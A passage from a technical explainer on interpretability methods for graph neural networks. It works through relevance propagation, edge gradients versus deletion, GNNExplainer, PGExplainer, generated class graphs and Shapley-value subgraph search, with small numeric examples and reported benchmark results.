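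In the scene graphs, the top pairs were shelf and toiletries for indoor scenes, blue sky and clouds for outdoor, ground and straw for country, and pole and traffic lights for urban. In the molecules, groups with three halogen atoms were prominent for BBBP, amides for BACE and aromatic rings for TOX21.

The scene-graph pairs make sense, but the labels came from keywords, and Pope and colleagues give them little weight. They say that only experiments can confirm the chemical groups. The method adds bonds after marking the atoms, so two neighbouring marked atoms always end up in the same piece, whether or not the network used the bond between them.

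### Relevance propagation

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses a more general network with features on edges as well as nodes. Each layer first updates every edge's features from their current values and those of the two nodes it joins. It then pools the features of each node's incoming edges, by sum, mean or maximum, and uses the result to update the node. The paper compares squared gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had introduced the last of these for image classifiers.

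Relevance propagation takes the reasoning behind gradient times input, that input i of a linear model contributes wᵢxᵢ to the score, and applies it to one neuron at a time. Suppose that neuron j has already received relevance Rⱼ, its part of the class score. Input i contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the neuron's total zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ, so it gets the same fraction of the neuron's relevance. Adding up over all the neurons that i feeds into gives

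Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

For each neuron j the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance scores of the input features add up to the class score. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the layer-wise conservation principle. It resembles the completeness axiom of integrated gradients.

When zⱼ is close to zero, the fractions become huge, so the ε-rule adds a small number with the same sign as zⱼ to the denominator, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains. A bias also takes a share of the relevance, which is then not assigned to any node or edge. The ε-rule printed in Baldassarre and Azizpour's paper keeps only positive contributions. That version couldn't produce the mixture of positive and negative scores in their examples, so they presumably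 used the signed version.

Here is a small example with a person who has one sick neighbour. Let t be the person's own state (1 for sick, −1 for healthy), s the neighbour's state, and v the contact between them (1 for physical, −1 for virtual). The score for "infected" is

S = t + 2·ReLU(s + v − 1)

With t = −1, s = 1 and v = 1, the ReLU gives 1 and the score is −1 + 2 = 1. The output's relevance of 1 splits into −1 for t and 2 for the hidden neuron. The neuron's inputs contributed 1, 1 and −1 to its total of 1, so its relevance splits into 2, 2 and −2:

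| Input | Value | Squared gradient | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own state | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neighbour's state | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Contact | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bias | – | – | −2 |

The squared gradient shows that the person's own state matters, but not that being healthy counted against the prediction. Relevance propagation shows both, but it is no better when the contact is virtual. The ReLU then gives 0, so both methods give the neighbour and the contact a score of 0, although the virtual contact prevented the infection.

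### A simulated infection

Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a one-layer network on a larger version of this problem. Each node is a person who is sick or healthy, and immune or not. Directed edges are virtual or physical contacts. A sick person infects everyone they have physical contact with, except immune people. The network predicts each person's state after one step. The training set had 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people, and the test graphs had up to 60. Nodes and edges also had meaningless features, which a good explanation should ignore.

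They coded yes-or-no features as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Relevance propagation multiplies by the input, so a feature coded as 0 would always get zero relevance, as a black pixel does with gradient times input.

In one example, the task is to explain why a healthy person, node 2, becomes infected by node 1. The squared gradient puts high relevance on node 2, because the score would be higher if node 2 had already been sick. This describes the network correctly but explains the infection poorly. Guided backpropagation identifies node 1 but gives very little importance to the contact between them. Relevance propagation gives positive scores to node 1's sickness and to the physical contact, and a negative score to node 2's good health.

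In another example, an immune person stays healthy among sick neighbours. Guided backpropagation misses the immunity because it discards negative signals, and immunity lowers the score. The signed gradient and relevance propagation both detect the immunity.

All three methods failed when a person had two sick neighbours and the network used max pooling. Max pooling passes on only one neighbour's value, so only that neighbour got any credit. With sum pooling, the explanations included both neighbours, but the network wrongly predicted that an immune person with many sick neighbours would become infected, because many small contributions added up. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest keeping max pooling and searching for all the inputs that would have led to a similar prediction.

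The paper discusses individual cases, which show the kinds of mistakes the methods make but not how common those mistakes are. Because the infection rule is known, the paper could have reported how often each method found the right cause.

### Solubility in water

The second task was to predict how well about 1,000 organic molecules dissolve in water, using networks with three to five layers. Each atom's features included its type and number of hydrogens. Each bond's features were its type, whether it was conjugated and whether it belonged to a ring. The output was a number instead of a class, so relevance measured how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted solubility.

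Relevance propagation mostly agreed with textbook chemistry. It gave positive scores to OH groups, which help a molecule dissolve, and negative scores to non-polar aromatic rings. In 4-hexylresorcinol, which had a predicted log-solubility of −2.59 and a measured one of −2.54, it scored the long hydrocarbon chain negatively and the two OH groups positively.

These explanations agree with chemistry, which makes them plausible, but they might still misrepresent the network. Baldassarre and Azizpour checked this for one molecule by changing the parts with the highest relevance. They first turned single bonds between carbon and oxygen into double bonds, then removed oxygen atoms. The predicted solubility fell. They had to choose each change by hand, because deleting atoms automatically would often leave something that isn't a molecule. The published solubility explanations all use relevance propagation,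 so the evidence for how it compares with gradients comes from the infection examples.

A later comparison on real data found that relevance propagation did no better than random marking. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) turned 4,391 images of breast tissue into graphs with cell nuclei as nodes, about 1,500 per image, and trained a network to distinguish benign, atypical and malignant tissue. For each method, they measured how much the marked nuclei differed between two classes in size, shape and other properties, and correlated these differences with three pathologists' rankings of which properties matter. Summed over the three pairs of classes, the correlation was 1.14 for Grad-CAM, −0.87 for relevance propagation and −0.86 for random marking.

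This measures agreement with experts, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The network classified only about three quarters of the images correctly, so it may have relied on different properties from those the pathologists used. Still, a method that does no better than random marking would be little use to them.

### What the node versions leave out

As on images, CAM needs a linear layer straight after the average but Grad-CAM doesn't, so Jaume and colleagues could use Grad-CAM on a network with a two-layer classifier after the readout. Neither method is directly useful for node classification, where the interesting question is which neighbours affected a node's class. The network computes node a's class from a's final features alone, so the gradient with respect to every other node's final features is zero, and a map from the last layer would highlight only node a.

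Gradients and relevance propagation do apply to node classification, as the infection task shows, but plain gradients seem to do badly there. *BAGEL* (2022) kept only the parts that each explanation selected, replaced the rest with random values and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. For gradients, it stayed the same in 15% to 19% of cases on Cora, which has seven classes, and in 37% to 43% on PubMed, which has three. Both results are close to chance. On graph classification, gradients did relatively well with most of the networks.

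The methods of Pope and colleagues score only nodes. Baldassarre and Azizpour could score edges because their edges had features. They note that without such features, neither gradients nor relevance reach the edges, even though the existence of a connection is itself evidence. One can instead differentiate with respect to the adjacency matrix, but a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and an edge is either present or absent. Yuan and colleagues note that ordinary relevance propagation on graphs treats the adjacency matrix as part of the network, so it assigns no relevance to the edges. Later versions of relevance propagation score whole walks through the graph.

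### Gradients on node features in 2026

Researchers still use these methods. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) includes saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional rule and integrated gradients among its node-level methods. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of molecular networks by hand so that they knew the correct explanation. With one of the two readouts, plain gradients failed because of saturation, while integrated gradients did best but still made some errors.

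Explaining many nodes of a large graph is slow, even though a single gradient takes little computation. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the slowness to gradient mixing. In the four-node chain, the gradient at c is 0.136 for node a's score and 0.222 for node b's. A single backward pass for both scores returns only the sum, 0.358, so each node needs its own pass. The paper splits the graph into parts and processes them in parallel.

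*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses integrated gradients to audit node classifiers for shortcuts, such as an author's name that reveals a paper's subject. For each class, it selects ten nodes whose hidden features differ as much as possible. It computes integrated gradients for each node's input features from a baseline of zeros, then averages the absolute values across the nodes to rank the features for that class. Zero is a natural baseline when each feature records whether a word is present.

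To test GRAFT, Sahoo and Mishra gave a planted feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others, then trained a new network. GRAFT ranked the planted feature first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, and second or third in the other two. They concede that counting which features are common in a class would also have found it. The gradients add evidence that the network uses the feature.

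Sahoo and Mishra also kept only the top 20 features per class and measured how much of the network's accuracy remained. On Cora, with a network called GIN, the features chosen by integrated gradients kept 72% of the accuracy and those chosen by gradient times input kept 41%, so dealing with saturation helps on graphs too. On Coauthor-CS, a graph linking computer scientists who have written papers together, GRAFT's features kept up to 90%, though choosing the most common features kept slightly more, 92%. On two graphs of Wikipedia pages, GRAFT's features kept only 20% to 35%, and on one of them random features kept 20%. Sahoo and Mishra conclude that the networks for these two graphs rely mainly on the links between pages, which a ranking of node features can't show.

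## Explaining a prediction that depends on edges

A ranking of node features can't explain a prediction if every node has the same features. Ying and colleagues built such a test, BA-Shapes, to evaluate their method GNNExplainer. It starts with a Barabási–Albert graph (hence "BA") of 300 nodes, which is a random graph where a few nodes have many neighbours and most have few. They attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes, then added random edges as noise. Each house is a square with a triangle on top and has five nodes and six edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside all houses.

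All the information is in the edges, but message passing can extract it. Take one unattached house, give every node the feature 1, and let each layer replace a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values:

| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The first layer counts neighbours, which doesn't separate the top from the bottom. After the second layer all three roles have different values.

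Ying and colleagues treat the edges of the house as the correct explanation for a node inside it. They score a method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the method ranks a random edge of the house above a random edge outside it.

### Five reasons why image methods might not transfer

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues give several reasons why methods for images may not suit a problem like this:

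- Graphs have no grid, and their nodes have different numbers of neighbours.
- The adjacency matrix is discrete. One can't improve a graph by small steps as one can an image, and a soft mask turns the 0s and 1s into fractions.
- Meaning often lies in structure, such as a motif, so scoring unlabelled nodes one at a time may be pointless.
- A node's class depends on messages that travel along walks, and image methods don't score walks.
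- Graphs are hard for people to read, and for some molecules even chemists don't know the right answer.

These objections are general arguments, not experimental findings, and some are stronger than others. Pope and colleagues applied CAM to molecules of any size, even though graphs lack a grid. Graphs are hard to read with any explanation method, including those designed for graphs. Discreteness is a more specific objection to gradients and masks, and small examples are enough to show when it matters.

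### The gradient for an edge

An edge's gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to that edge's entry in the adjacency matrix, treated as a continuous variable and evaluated at its usual value of 1. Edge occlusion deletes the edge and records how far the score falls. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, while occlusion takes one forward pass per edge.

A weight of 0.99 means that the edge passes on 99% of each message. No training graph contained such an edge, so training never directly tested how the network responds to one. Gradients for text have the same weakness.

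Even in a network with no nonlinearity, the gradient for an edge can differ from the effect of deleting that edge. For example, two nodes, a and b, each have the feature 1 and are joined by an edge of weight w. Two linear layers sum the neighbours' values, multiplied by the edge weight, without self-loops, and all learned weights are 1. After the first layer, b has received a's feature through the edge and holds the value w. In the second layer this value returns to a through the same edge, so the output at a is w². At w = 1 the gradient is 2w = 2, but deleting the edge lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0.

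The gradient doesn't double every score; if it did, the doubling would be harmless. In the chain b–a–d–e, with the same kind of network, suppose a has the feature 1, e has 1.5, and b and d have 0. Three walks bring a signal to a in two steps: from a to b and back, from a to d and back, and from e through d. The output is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5.

| Edge | Gradient | Drop after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
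| a–b | 2 | 1 |
| a–d | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| d–e | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient ranks a–b above d–e, and deletion ranks them the other way round. In a linear network of this kind, the gradient counts a walk once for every time it uses the edge, while deletion counts it only once. (If each direction of an edge has its own weight, the mismatch first appears with three layers, when a signal can cross from a to b, return, and cross again.)

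The mismatch disappears if the edge has a separate weight in each layer. For the two joined nodes, the output is then w₁w₂. The derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂, which is 1, and deleting the edge from the first layer alone also lowers the output by 1. The same holds for w₂ and the second layer. The two gradients add up to 2, the gradient for the shared weight. Each layer gets full credit because deleting the edge from either one reduces the output to 0.

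For a single edge, integrated gradients also fix the problem without separating the layers. The gradient 2w has an average of 1 between w = 0 and w = 1, which equals the effect of deleting the edge, as completeness requires.

Ying and colleagues object to edge gradients for another reason, a severe form of saturation. They argue that gradients on discrete inputs can be very large, but only over very small intervals. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0.4 to 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is 10 inside that interval and 0 at w = 1, although deleting the edge would lower the score by 1. They conclude that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks behave like this, and their own results are more favorable to gradients than this conclusion suggests.

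### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that is enough to preserve the prediction. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph G_S:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain. A graph with 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰ subgraphs, so trying them all is impossible. GNNExplainer replaces the choice of subgraph with a soft mask:

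1. It takes the node's computation graph, the part of the graph that can affect the prediction.
2. It gives each edge a number Mᵢⱼ and converts it with a sigmoid into a weight ωᵢⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the adjacency matrix by these weights, runs the network on the result, and computes the loss below.
4. It adjusts the numbers Mᵢⱼ by gradient descent and repeats from step 3.
5. It discards edges with low weights and presents the rest as the explanation.

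The loss is

−log P(y) + α·Σ ωᵢⱼ + β·(average entropy of the ωᵢⱼ)

where P(y) is the probability of the class being explained. The first term keeps that class likely. The second penalises large explanations. The entropy of one weight is −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω), which is 0.69 at ω = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99, so the third term pushes weights towards 0 or 1.

This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's preservation mask for images, with edges in place of pixels. An edge weight of 0.6 can still introduce evidence, as a half-transparent pixel can. The derivation also has a gap. The mask gives each edge a probability, so the proper objective averages the uncertainty over random subgraphs. GNNExplainer instead feeds the average subgraph to the network once, which gives an upper bound on the proper objective only if the network is convex. Neural networks generally aren't. Ying and colleagues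 acknowledge this and report that the procedure still tends to find good explanations.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn from other nodes instead of zeros, because with zeros, a feature whose value is already near zero could never seem important. The black ball in a photograph poses the same problem.

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with edge gradients and with attention weights, which came from a separately trained network that learns how much weight each node should give each neighbour. They tested the methods on BA-Shapes and three other datasets. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. The other two start with a binary tree, and one attaches six-node rings to it while the other attaches 3 by 3 grids.

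| Method | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| Edge gradient | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 17.1% over the gradient and attention, and a maximum of 43.0% over attention on Tree-Grid. The improvement over the gradient alone averages 13% and is 5% on BA-Shapes. The gradient does badly only on Tree-Grid. Grids contain many overlapping cycles, and Ying and colleagues had argued that edges that matter only in combination are hard to score separately. This may explain the gradient's poor result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

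### One explainer for many predictions

GNNExplainer must run a new search for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a second network to produce the masks, much as Dabkowski and Gal did for images. To score the edge between i and j for the prediction at node v, this network receives the final hidden features of i, j and v. Including v lets the same edge matter for one node and not for another. To explain the classification of a whole graph, the network receives only the features of i and j.

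During training, the Gumbel-Softmax formula turns each score into a random weight close to 0 or 1. The loss is similar to GNNExplainer's but summed over many predictions. Once trained, the explainer can score the edges of a new graph without another search.

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer's AUCs were up to 13.0% higher than GNNExplainer's for node classification and up to 24.7% higher for graph classification. The gain is smaller on BA-Shapes, where Wizwand's online list of results, *Node Classification Explanation on BA-SHAPES synthetic (test)*, gives 0.963 for PGExplainer and 0.925 for GNNExplainer. PGExplainer was also up to 108 times faster, but that figure excludes the time needed to train the explainer, so the advantage is smaller with only a few predictions to explain.

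Part of the gain on molecules depends on what counts as correct. Both papers use MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, some of which cause mutations in bacteria. GNNExplainer highlights a carbon ring along with NH₂ and NO₂ groups, which Ying and colleagues count as a success. Luo and colleagues treat only the two chemical groups as correct because carbon rings occur in both classes, so GNNExplainer scores lower for highlighting the ring. Their argument makes sense as chemistry, but the network may still have used the ring.

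### Image methods applied to edges

*Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) adapts three image methods to score edges. Its saliency method differentiates the output with respect to the messages that pass through an edge. The gradient with respect to an edge weight also multiplies this derivative by the message, so it is closer to gradient times input. The paper's version of Grad-CAM weights the messages by average gradients, and its version of LIME weakens random sets of edges and fits a linear model to the outputs.

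The tests used BA-Shapes and small molecules from the QM9 dataset. On QM9, a network had to detect aromatic molecules, and the correct explanation was the benzene ring. The scores measure how well the top five or six edges match the correct ones.

| Method | BA-Shapes | Benzene ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Deleting each edge | 0.80 | 0.90 |
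| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Simple saliency beats GNNExplainer on both tasks. The table includes the original paper's score of 0.93 for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, but that was an AUC, so it isn't comparable with the rest. The change in the methods' order between the columns is more striking. Grad-CAM, for example, is barely better than chance on the houses but does well on the rings.

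Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that LIME does worse on BA-Shapes because the nodes have no features, so nothing meaningful passes through the edges. This can't be the whole reason, because deleting single edges scored 0.80 on the same graph, so the messages must have carried something the network used. LIME's linear model may also be a poor fit for a network that detects shapes.

The methods were tested on Cora and two other real graphs by removing the top-ranked edges and measuring how far the output fell. LIME and single deletion did best, which is unsurprising since both choose edges by a similar procedure. LIME was much faster on large graphs. On a network of Amazon products, it took 79 seconds on average, compared with 705 for deleting each edge in turn.

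### When a learned mask follows the gradient's sign

The GNNExplainer paper presented the method as an alternative to gradients, but it trains its mask by gradient descent, which relies on edge gradients. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences.

In a graph network with one linear layer and two classes, the score is a sum with one term per neighbour. If the terms are 2, 0.1 and −1, the class is most probable when we keep the first two edges and drop the third, so the best mask is 1, 1, 0. The mask shows only the sign of each contribution, so the first two edges both get a 1 even though the first contributes 20 times as much as the second.

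With more layers, the best weight for an edge is still 1 if the score rises with that weight over the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score falls over the whole range. In the chain b–a–d–e, raising any of the three weights raises the score, so the best mask keeps all three edges at 1, although deleting an edge lowers the score by between 1 and 2.5, depending on the edge.

The penalties change this result less than one might expect. The size penalty pushes every weight down with the same force α, which removes edges with no effect or a very weak one, but in the chain a typical α of 0.005 is too small to remove anything. The entropy penalty has no force at ω = 0.5, the average starting weight. After the first step, it pushes each weight further in the direction it has already moved. This only speeds up the search if the gradient keeps its sign, but if the sign changes, the penalty could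 presumably hold a weight on the wrong side of 0.5.

GNNExplainer gives a score of zero both to edges that count against the class and to edges that don't matter. He and colleagues demonstrated this with a graph of 2,000 nodes, 10 of them red, 10 blue and the rest grey, in which a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's mask had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with that of Positive Gradients, a trivial method that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovers the negative evidence. The difference between the masks for the two classes had a similarity of 0.974 with the ordinary edge gradients, which take a single backward pass.

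In a harder task, a four-layer network had to predict how many steps each node was from an infected one. The masks from GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.847. Cosine similarity is usually high for masks without negative values, so this is less impressive than it sounds. For example, a mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of 0.71 with one that keeps half of them. He et al. therefore include random and full masks in their comparisons.

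They also trained three types of graph network with one to five layers on eight real datasets to check how often the sign condition holds. They lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the sign changed. It changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification, so the theorem hardly applies there. The masks still resembled Positive Gradients in many of these cases. He and colleagues attribute this to the penalties and to the direction in which most signs changed, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

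For node classification, then, discreteness is less of an obstacle to gradients than it seemed. The gradient at w = 1 usually has the same sign as at every smaller weight, so its sign correctly shows whether an edge helps or hurts. The size of the gradient is less reliable, as in the chain example, and GNNExplainer makes little use of size. He and colleagues suggest that this may be why plain edge gradients have beaten GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

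### Layerwise gradients and layerwise deletion

He and colleagues also prove the general version of the result for two joined nodes. In a linear network with L layers, every walk that reaches the output uses exactly one edge in each layer. If an edge has its own weight in layer ℓ, the output is therefore a linear function of that weight. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the layerwise gradient at 1 equals the drop in output when the edge is deleted from that layer by changing its weight from 1 to 0.

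The scores within one layer also add up to the output, and removing any set of edges from that layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. In the chain b–a–d–e, the second-layer edge from b to a scores 1 and the one from d to a scores 2.5, for a total of 3.5. Adding scores across both layers would count the output twice.

ReLUs break the equality. Suppose the output is ReLU(ω₁ + ω₂ − 1.5) for two edges in the same layer. With both edges present, the output is 0.5 and each gradient is 1, but deleting either edge lowers the output by only 0.5. He and colleagues extend a version of the result to ReLU networks by assuming that every ReLU is active at random, independently and with the same probability. ReLUs in trained networks don't behave this way, so the experiments matter more than this extension. In the infection task, where the network used ReLUs, layerwise gradients and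 layerwise deletion gave very similar results in all four layers. He and colleagues report that the real datasets also support the relationship.

This takes less computation than deleting edges one layer at a time and can be used instead. It doesn't replace deleting an edge from the input graph, which removes the edge from all layers at once. In networks that use Kipf and Welling's scaling, deleting an edge also changes the weights of neighbouring edges, which the linear analysis leaves out.

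### Generating a graph for a class

The search that Simonyan and colleagues used to make an image for a class fails on graphs, partly because the adjacency matrix is discrete. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons. An abstract graph is hard to interpret, whereas a blurry, abstract image of a dog can still be informative. The generated graph may also break rules that have no gradient, such as the limit on how many bonds an atom can form.

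XGNN therefore builds a graph one edge at a time. A second network, the generator, looks at the current graph and picks a starting node. It then picks an end node, which may be another node in the graph or a new one from a list of types, such as carbon or oxygen. The reward for the new edge has three parts:

- the probability of the target class for the new graph, minus the probability under random guessing
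- the same quantity averaged over ten ways of completing the graph
- a penalty if the edge breaks a rule

If the total is negative, XGNN takes the edge back. The generator learns by policy gradients.

In one test, a network distinguished graphs with cycles from graphs without. All the graphs that XGNN generated for the first class contained cycles, and none of those for the second did. With a limit of three nodes, the best generated graph had a probability of 0.754, the highest of any three-node graph. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network very likely detects cycles. But it may have relied on whether a graph has nodes with just one neighbour, which is easier because the network received each node's number of neighbours as input. The acyclic graphs were stars, trees and paths, which always have such nodes, while the cyclic graphs were grids, rings, wheels and ladders, which have none.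 A cycle in a generated graph therefore doesn't show whether the network looks for cycles or for the absence of nodes with one neighbour.

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, return to gradients. They give every possible edge a probability, sample nearly discrete graphs with the Gumbel-Softmax formula, and adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent. So discrete edges rule out only the simplest form of the image method. To keep the graphs realistic, they reward similarity between the generated graph's hidden features and the average for real graphs of the class, rather than writing rules by hand. Without this reward, the graphs generated for mutagenic molecules had a higher class score but no NO₂ group.

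On a smaller dataset, also called MUTAG, with 188 molecules, GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class compared with 128 for XGNN. Its graphs had an average class probability of 1.000, while XGNN's had 0.986 for one class and 0.991 for the other. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, repeated the experiments and confirmed GNNInterpreter's speed, but not the claim that its graphs represent their class better than XGNN's. On the original datasets, results varied with the random starting point, and good ones required tuning by someone who knew what the graphs should look like. The explanations were reliably faithful and realistic only on a dataset they added of Reddit discussion threads, whose graphs have hundreds of nodes. When Wang and Shen tried to reproduce XGNN, they could not obtain similar results on the cycle test.

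A generated graph is more useful as a hypothesis to test on the network. Wang and Shen did this for a network that recognised motifs, including a house with a cross in its square, with 99.6% accuracy. The graph they generated for the crossed house was not a crossed house, but the network assigned it a probability of 1. They guessed from this graph that the network uses only the number of neighbours each coloured node has. They drew eight other motifs that fit this rule and attached each one to 5,000 random graphs. The network misclassified 55% to 88% of these graphs as the crossed house, depending on the motif.

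## Subgraphs and walks in sentence graphs and molecules

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges of a molecule may be scattered across it. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation should instead be a connected subgraph. Motifs such as chemical groups often determine a graph's function, people find disconnected nodes hard to interpret, and separate scores for nodes and edges leave out their interactions. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) also searches only connected subgraphs and limits the number of edges.

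Only the point about interactions bears directly on faithfulness. A connected subgraph is easier to read and so more plausible, but a network may not use the groups that chemists recognise. And if a network relies on two NO₂ groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected explanation has to leave one out or include all the atoms in between.

### Film reviews as graphs

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues use two examples from BBBP, the blood-brain barrier dataset, to show how hard it is to judge explanations of molecules. One explanation marks a chain of carbon and nitrogen atoms and the other marks a ring, and they concede that neither means much to a non-chemist.

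Graph-SST2 turns about 70,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews into graphs. Each is labelled positive or negative, and the average length is ten words. Every word is a node, and a grammar parser adds an edge from each word to the words that depend on it. In one negative example, the explanation marks "has nothing fresh", and anyone can judge whether that makes sense.

Each node's features are 768 numbers from the language model BERT. The survey used BERT without training it on sentiment, because such training might encode the label in the word features and leave little for the graph network to learn. Two-layer graph networks classified between 87.3% and 90.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 91.2% for BERT trained on the task. However, BERT mixes information between words even without that training. If it read whole sentences, the features of "fresh" already contained information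 about "nothing" before the graph network passed any messages along edges, so the evidence at a word that a method marks may come partly from other words.

### Shapley values for three words

The subgraph method of Yuan, Yu and colleagues, SubgraphX, scores its candidates with Shapley values, which divide a total among the players of a game. Take the words "not", "very" and "good" as players, and suppose a network gives these scores for "negative":

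| Words present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| not | 1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | −2 |
| not, very | 1 |
| not, good | 5 |
| very, good | −4 |
| not, very, good | 3 |

Now add the words one at a time and record how much each changes the score. In the order "good", "not", "very", the changes are −2, 7 and −2. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all six orders, which gives 4 for "not", −1 for "very" and 0 for "good". The values add up to 3, the score of the full phrase. In general, for a set of players P,

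φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other players. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The word "good" gets a value of 0 because its effects cancel over the six orders. It lowers the score whenever it comes before "not" and raises it whenever it comes after. A reader who saw only the word scores might wrongly conclude that "good" doesn't matter.

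SubgraphX treats a whole subgraph as one player and each remaining node as another. With "not good" as one player, its value is 5 if it is added before "very" and 3 if it is added after, for an average of 4. This equals the sum of the separate values for "not" and "good". The two calculations differ only when at least two nodes inside the subgraph interact jointly with something outside it. A subgraph's Shapley value therefore includes the interactions but doesn't show them separately, and here it doesn't distinguish "not good" from "not" alone.

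### Searching connected subgraphs

A chain of ten words has only 55 connected subgraphs, but if nine words all attach to a tenth, there are 521. Molecules of 24 atoms can have far more, and each one needs its own Shapley value. SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, to examine only a small share of them:

1. It starts from the whole graph.
2. It considers removing one of up to 12 nodes. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece.
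3. It chooses the removal with the highest value of Q + λR·√N/(1 + C). Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that this removal has led to so far, and R is the Shapley value of the subgraph it produces directly. C counts how often the search has made this choice, N is the total for all the choices at this point, and λ controls how much the search explores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the subgraph is small enough, then records its score.

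The published experiments ran this search 20 times per graph and returned the final subgraph with the highest score. The order of removals matters. On BBBP, considering the atoms with the fewest neighbours first took 107 seconds per molecule and gave a fidelity of 0.661, while starting with the best-connected atoms took 22 seconds and gave 0.610. (Fidelity here means Fidelity+.)

To compute a Shapley value, SubgraphX sets the features of absent nodes to zero and leaves the edges in place, because graph networks are sensitive to changes in structure. It averages over 100 random sets of other nodes instead of going through every order. In a network with L layers, it draws these sets only from nodes within L steps of the subgraph, which is the range of message passing.

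Computing the Shapley values exactly for 50 molecules from BBBP took more than ten hours. Sampling from the whole molecule took 865 seconds per graph and reached a fidelity of 0.53, while SubgraphX took 78 seconds and reached 0.55. According to the paper, its approximation makes the search 11 times faster, but the slower version also drew ten times as many samples. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, but its fidelity was only 0.19.

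### Interactions outside the range

The restriction to L steps can fail even in a tiny network. Take a chain a–b–c in which every node has the feature 1. A single layer adds each node's feature to those of its neighbours, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, and the readout sums the results. Node b gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the others give 0, so the output is 1. Setting any node to zero makes the output 0, so each node has an exact Shapley value of 1/3. But c is two steps from a, so SubgraphX always sets c to zero when it scores a. The output is then 0 with or without a, so a's score is 0.

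Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) show in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that, with a linear readout, a group of nodes can contribute jointly only if some node receives messages from all of them. In the chain, a and c meet this condition because b receives messages from both. Counting only such groups makes exact calculation possible for many molecules. For one with 30 atoms, their method needed 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion. The method is still slow for dense graphs and for networks with many layers.

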